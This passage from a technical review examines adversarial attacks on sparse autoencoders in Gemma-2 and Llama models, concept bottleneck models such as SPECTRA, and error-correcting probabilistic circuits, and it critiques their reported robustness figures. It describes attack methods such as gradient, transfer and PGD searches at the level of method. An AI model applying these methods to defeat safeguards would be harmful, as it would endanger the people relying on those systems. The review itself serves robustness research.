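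These findings are compatible because Li and colleagues attacked the list of active units, whereas Saiyed and colleagues attacked the model's answers. An SAE could make the answers harder to manipulate while its list of active units remained easy to change.

They also varied the number of active units in one model, Gemma-2 9B. Attacks built against this model succeeded 77.3% of the time when it had no SAE.

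| Average number of active units | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the same attacks once the SAE was added | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

This is the most direct evidence that activation sparsity can help a model resist attacks, but the attacker in this test did not know about the SAE. A sparser SAE usually reconstructs the activations less accurately, which may be enough to make an attack tuned to the original model fail. An attacker who accounted for the SAE might get around it at any of these settings.

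Saiyed and colleagues argue that hidden gradients do not explain their results, because attackers could compute gradients through the SAE. But gradients can be computable and still misleading, as they were in a k-winners-take-all network. The drop in success for the gradient-free attack is better evidence. However, the paper describes its main success rates in one place as coming from attacks built against the model with the SAE, and in another from attacks transferred from the original model.

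The searches may also have been too short. When Saiyed and colleagues tripled the number of steps in the gradient attack on a Llama model with an SAE, the resulting attacks' success rate against the same model without the SAE rose from 24% to 64%. The shorter search had evidently missed stronger attacks, so the main results may overstate how much protection the SAE gives.

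## Training for stability, and what it does to sparsity

Most of the studies above start with a sparse model and measure whether it resists attacks. Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA (May 2026), instead trains a CBM so that an attacker has to move the concept values further to change the class. He reports that the model's concepts become sparser as a by-product.

### A loss that rewards distance

For each training image, SPECTRA estimates $\delta_{\min}$, the smallest change in concept values that changes the head's prediction, with the Euclidean formula given earlier. It then adds a stability term to the training loss:

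$$\mathcal L_{\text{stability}}=-\log\left(1+\|\delta_{\min}\|_2^2\right),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}+\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_s\,\mathcal L_{\text{stability}}.$$

The stability term falls as an image's distance from a change of class grows, so training favours heads that keep every image far from such a change. The term's strength $\lambda_s$ rises to its full value over the first five of 50 passes through the data, so that the concept predictor can learn first.

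Sridhar tested SPECTRA on 15 of CUB's 200 species. A ResNet-18 turned each photograph into 512 features. A linear layer turned those into 312 concept values between 0 and 1, and a linear head turned the concept values into 15 class scores. Attackability is one divided by the distance, averaged over images.

| Strength $\lambda_s$ | Reported norm of the change | Attackability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
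| 0 | 0.46 | 2.196 | 72.2% |
| 0.004 | 0.58 | 1.736 | 77.3% |
| 0.075 | 0.84 | 1.189 | 73.3% |
| 0.079 | 1.97 | 0.507 | 70.7% |
| 0.083 | 14.30 | 0.070 | 70.2% |
| 0.092 | 236.07 | 0.004 | 60.2% |
| 0.100 | 4,249.58 | 0.000 | 61.6% |
| 0.300 | 49,129,937 | 0.000 | 54.9% |
| 1.000 | 36,764,692 | 0.000 | 46.0% |

According to the abstract, SPECTRA raises the norm from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the original, but no setting in the table does both. Accuracy stays that close at a strength of 0.083, which Sridhar recommends, but the norm there is 14.30. The norm exceeds 4,200 at a strength of 0.100, where accuracy is 10.6 points below the original. The text also gives a norm of over 4,000 for a strength of 0.092, where the table has 236.07, and puts the original model's attackability at 3.8054 rather than 2.196.

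Even the small loss of accuracy is uncertain. With CUB's usual split, 15 species have about 435 test images, so a loss of two points is about nine images. Accuracy was also five points higher with a stability term of strength 0.004 than with none, and some of that gain may be chance.

The two robustness columns are one piece of evidence, because each is almost exactly the reciprocal of the other. This would be surprising if Sridhar had averaged them separately. For example, if two images have distances of 1 and 3, their average attackability is 0.67, but the reciprocal of their average distance is 0.5. He probably calculated the norm from the average attackability.

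### Longer than the longest possible distance

The larger norms cannot be the lengths of the smallest changes that alter the head's prediction, because those lengths are at most $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7. Each of the 312 concept values lies between 0 and 1, so no two images can be farther apart than that. If the head calls one image a cardinal and another a tanager, giving the first image the second one's concept values changes its class. Such a change exists for every image as long as the head predicts more than one class. Allowing an attacker to push values below 0 or above 1 cannot make the smallest change longer.

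At a strength of 0.100, the model correctly classified 61.6% of images from 15 species, so it was predicting more than one class. Yet the reported norm is 240 times the maximum.

The 14.30 at the recommended setting is below 17.7, but it is too large to be an average. A straight line between the concept values of two images in different classes leaves the first class's region before it enters the second's. The distances the two images need to leave their regions therefore add up to at most 17.7, and their average is at most 8.8. If no class has more than half of the images, every image can be paired with one from another class, so the average over all images is also at most 8.8.

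The limit is lower still for real birds. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021) reports that CUB photographs have an average of 31.4 of the 312 attributes marked as present, and never more than 71. The labels of two photographs can therefore differ in at most 142 places, a distance of at most 11.9. Sridhar defines his metric on these labels, so the average should be no more than about 6.

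### What the norm may be measuring

The norm may measure the distance to a class that the model never predicts. Sridhar defines the metric as the minimum over all possible target classes, but his loss does not specify a target. If his code used the same target for every image, training could push the boundary between that class and the cardinal thousands of units away, beyond any possible concept values, while the boundary with the tanager was still only 0.5 away. The model would then misclassify every photograph of the target species, which would lower its accuracy by about 7 points. But a distance of 4,250 would require either an extremely low score for the target class, which the class loss would penalize on every photograph of that species, or extremely small differences between the classes' weights.

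Small weights could inflate the norm even without a fixed target. The true distance is $m/\|v\|_2$, where $m$ is the margin and $v$ is the difference between two classes' weights. Shrinking every weight and bias by the same factor does not change this distance. Sridhar's formula is $(m+\epsilon)/\|v\|_2$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that puts the target class just ahead. Suppose $m$ is 0.46, $\|v\|_2$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01 (an assumed value, since Sridhar does not give one). The formula returns 0.47. If training divides all the weights and biases by a million, the predictions and the true distance stay the same, but the formula returns about 10,000.

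Under this formula the training loss has no minimum. As the scores shrink towards zero, the class error levels off at the error of a uniform guess, which is $\log 15$, or about 2.7, but the stability term can keep falling without limit. Once that term is strong enough to start shrinking the scores, little would stop the shrinking, which could explain why the norm jumps abruptly between 0.079 and 0.083.

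Sridhar calls the jump a phase transition and attributes it to a bound that grows exponentially with $\lambda_s$:

$$\mathbb E\,\|\delta_{\min}\|_2^2\;\ge\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda_s\,\mathbb E[\mathcal L_{\text{stability}}]}{2}\right)-1.$$

This explains very little. The right-hand side of the bound already contains the stability loss, and therefore the distances it is meant to predict. Even with the reported norm of 4,250 substituted in, the bound guarantees a norm of only about 1.1 at a strength of 0.100.

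The third candidate is Sridhar's full algorithm, which is stricter than necessary because it fixes the target's exact lead over every rival. This can make the change far larger than it needs to be. Suppose the target must gain at least 1 on one rival and at least 2 on another, and that changing two concepts by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ gains it $\delta_1$ on the first rival and $\delta_1+0.001\,\delta_2$ on the second. Raising the first concept by 2 is enough to win, but meeting both requirements exactly takes a change of 1 in the first concept and 1,000 in the second. With 15 species there are 14 such requirements, and a loss that rewards long distances might push the weights towards values that make these requirements nearly conflict.

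Anyone with the trained weights could find out which explanation is right by calculating $m/\|v\|_2$ for each image and each rival, without the constant, and taking the smallest result. SPECTRA may well have increased that distance to some extent. The rise from 0.46 to 1.97 at the weaker settings is at least possible, and would be a fourfold improvement if real.

### Smaller weights are not sparser weights

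Sridhar's evidence for sparsity is a "sparsity loss" that falls from 0.9457 without the stability term to 0.3946 at a strength of 0.10 and 0.0084 at 1.00. He concludes that only the most essential concepts remain active, but he does not define the sparsity loss or include it in the total loss. The training algorithm also lists a fourth weight, $\lambda_r$, but never uses it. It may be left over from an earlier version.

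The figure cannot refer to a smaller vocabulary, because the model has 312 concepts throughout. It is also unlikely to refer to activation sparsity, because the concept predictor ends in a function that never outputs exactly zero. The stability term also uses the true concept labels, so it trains the head and affects the predictor only indirectly.

The sparsity loss may be the total or average absolute value of the head's weights. If so, it would fall whenever the weights shrank, even if none reached zero. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 have a total absolute value of 1.0. Dividing them by 100 reduces the total to 0.01, but the class still depends on three concepts and still counts three towards NEC.

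There is some theoretical reason to expect shrinking rather than zeros. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared two kinds of adversarial training for linear models. They show that the worst-case squared error for an example with inputs $x$ and target $t$ is

$$\left(|t-x^\top w|+\delta\,\|w\|_*\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's limit and $\|w\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures the attack. They predicted the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten measurements. Training against a limit on the largest change gave almost the same weights as the Lasso, with many exact zeros. Training against a limit on Euclidean length behaved like ridge regression, which has an L2 penalty and makes weights smaller without removing them, until the limit was so large that every weight became zero. SPECTRA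 measures distance by Euclidean length, so it resembles the second case, although it rewards distance instead of training on attacked examples.

If the sparsity loss does measure weight size, Sridhar's two sets of results are hard to reconcile. With the stability term at a strength of 0.10, the loss is only 2.4 times smaller than without the term, while the norm is about 9,000 times larger. Uniformly smaller weights could not produce that increase, so the full algorithm would then be the more likely cause.

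The results do not include a count of non-zero weights at each strength, so they do not show whether SPECTRA makes the head sparser. They are therefore not evidence that stability training produces sparsity, or that sparsity produces stability.

In *SSCD*, Nguyen, Thaker and colleagues use sparsity to defend against attacks that change something irrelevant to the task, such as adding snow to a picture of a dog. A language model first lists concepts that matter for the task. The image's features are then rebuilt from a few of those concepts plus a remainder, which should absorb the snow, and a linear classifier receives only the few concepts. This is activation sparsity, and they report that it compares well with other defences on ImageNet. The protection depends on the attack being irrelevant to the task, so an attacker who added something that resembled a listed concept could still get it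 into the sparse code.

### What a test on pixels would need

Sridhar shows two attacked photographs. In one, a PGD attack with a limit of 0.1 made the original model mistake a black-footed albatross for a least auklet. In the other, noise with a limit of 0.4 made it mistake a sooty albatross for a Laysan albatross. SPECTRA's prediction stayed the same both times. He gives no success rates for attacks on pixels, and two chosen examples are very weak evidence.

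*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers testing a defence should state the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits, and assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence. They should then try as hard as they can to break it with attacks designed for it. The paper considers withstanding an attacker who is unaware of the defence a bare minimum that suggests nothing about later attacks.

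Such an attack on SPECTRA would go through the whole model, from pixels to concepts to class. A defence that forces an attacker to make larger changes in concept space may not force them to make larger changes to the pixels.

The usual starting point is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It contains two versions of the APGD attack described earlier, an attack that searches for the nearest class boundary, and one that needs no gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark.

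Croce and Hein also found that PGD can fail when a classifier's class scores are very large, which could matter a good deal here. PGD usually tries to increase the cross-entropy, which depends on the scale of the scores even though the prediction does not. One classifier had scores so large that its gradients vanished in the computer's arithmetic. PGD hardly worked on it until they divided the scores by a constant, which left every prediction the same.

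SPECTRA may have the opposite problem. If its scores are tiny, all 15 classes have nearly equal probability, and PGD pushes the right class below the average of its 14 rivals instead of towards the nearest one. Croce and Hein's alternative loss avoids this:

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so this doesn't affect the attack.

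A researcher could adapt the earlier experiment on heads of varying sparsity by training several models at each strength. The researcher should raise the limit on the attack until every attack succeeds. If an attacker who may replace the entire picture still fails, the attack is faulty. Counting the non-zero weights in the same models would show whether sparsity and robustness rise together.

### Tolerating false concepts

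Chen and Zhao presented the error-correcting model described earlier, a robust neural probabilistic circuit (RNPC), at NeurIPS in 2025. Their approach changes how the model combines concepts instead of making the concepts harder to falsify.

The ordinary version of the model looks up each exact combination of attribute values. RNPC groups combinations by class. Let $V_y$ be the combinations that are common in the data for class $y$, and $d$ the smallest number of attributes in which combinations from two classes differ. The neighbourhood $N(y)$ contains $V_y$ and every rare combination that differs from one of its members in at most $r=\lfloor (d-1)/2\rfloor$ attributes. The score of class $y$ for an image $x$ is then

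$$\sum_{y'} P\big(A\in N(y')\mid x\big)\sum_{a\in V_{y'}}P(y\mid a),$$

where $A$ is the image's combination of attributes. The score adds up the probability of each whole neighbourhood, then multiplies it by what the common combinations in that neighbourhood imply about the class.

Suppose a no-entry sign is red, circular and has a slash, and the only other sign is blue, square and has an arrow. The two differ in three attributes, so $r$ is 1. The model gives each correct attribute a probability of 0.95, and an attack then lowers that of "red" to 0.10.

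| Probability | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly red, circle and slash | 0.857 | 0.090 |
| At least two of the three | 0.993 | 0.912 |

The ordinary version depends on the first row. After the attack, most of the probability in that row is on a blue circle with a slash, a combination that never occurs in the data and gives little information about the class. RNPC depends on the second row, which the attack hardly changes.

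### What the theorem guarantees

Chen and Zhao compare the two versions under a condition borrowed from differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data. The condition is that no permitted change to the image can multiply the probability of any attribute value by more than $e^{\epsilon}$. With $K$ attributes, the class probabilities of the ordinary version then shift by at most

$$\frac{|A_1|\cdots|A_K|}{2}\,\alpha,\qquad \alpha=e^{K\epsilon}-1,$$

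where $|A_k|$ is the number of values that attribute $k$ can take. For RNPC the limit is just $\alpha$. With five digits of ten values each, the ordinary version's limit is 50,000 times as large.

The number of attributes still matters for RNPC because $\alpha$ grows exponentially with $K$. A shift in probability cannot exceed 1, so the limit is informative only if $\alpha$ is below 1, which for five attributes requires $\epsilon$ below 0.14. Chen and Zhao set $\epsilon$ to 0.5 when they tested the condition by adding noise to the images. For five attributes this gives an $\alpha$ of 11.2, so the limit guarantees nothing. RNPC still beat the ordinary version in that test.

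The theorem also compares only upper limits, and the real shifts could be far below both. A second theorem compares the versions more directly, but it is weak because it allows RNPC's limit to exceed the ordinary version's by a factor of $1/c$, where $c$ is the minimum probability that every class's neighbourhood must have on every image. The neighbourhoods do not overlap, so with ten classes $c$ is at most 0.1 and the factor is at least ten.

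### Gains and costs

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. On unaltered images, all the models that Chen and Zhao tested were at least 98.5% accurate. When an attack targeted one digit in a three-digit task, RNPC was up to 45 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative. When it targeted two digits in a five-digit task, the lead was 37 points. RNPC can correct one error in the first task and two in the second, and its lead tended to shrink when attacks targeted more digits than that. On computer-generated faces, it did no better than the ordinary version, which was already robust.

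They also tried making the neighbourhoods larger than $r$ allows. In the five-digit task, a radius of 5 puts every combination in every neighbourhood, so the model ignores the image. Its accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack. The model is useless, but it gets a perfect score on Chen and Zhao's measure of robustness, which is how far the class probabilities shift. SPECTRA's results also show that a model can score well on robustness while classifying poorly, since accuracy fell to 46% while the reported norm reached the millions.

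RNPC's main drawback is that it needs classes that differ in many attributes. For the five-digit task, Chen and Zhao allowed only ten of the 100,000 possible combinations, and on the original collection of road signs RNPC could not correct any errors. They suggest listing an attribute more than once to make the classes differ more, but an image change that makes one copy wrong would probably make the others wrong too. New attributes would be more useful, but someone would have to label them.

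Their attacks also do not meet the standard that Carlini and colleagues set, because they are designed to make the attributes wrong, not to change the final class. An attacker who knew the rule would find the nearest rival class and falsify just enough attributes to reach its neighbourhood.

Error correction also raises the minimum vocabulary above the eight yes-or-no concepts needed to distinguish 200 bird species. To correct any two errors, the model must reserve for each species its own pattern and every pattern that differs from it in one or two places. With 14 concepts, that is 106 patterns per species, or 21,200 in total, but only 16,384 exist. The model therefore needs at least 15 concepts, and probably many more, because the patterns of real species are not chosen to be far apart. The 21-concept code described earlier, in which each species has its own pair of active concepts, could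 not correct even one error. Two species that share a concept differ in only two places, so a single concept error can leave the model unable to tell them apart.
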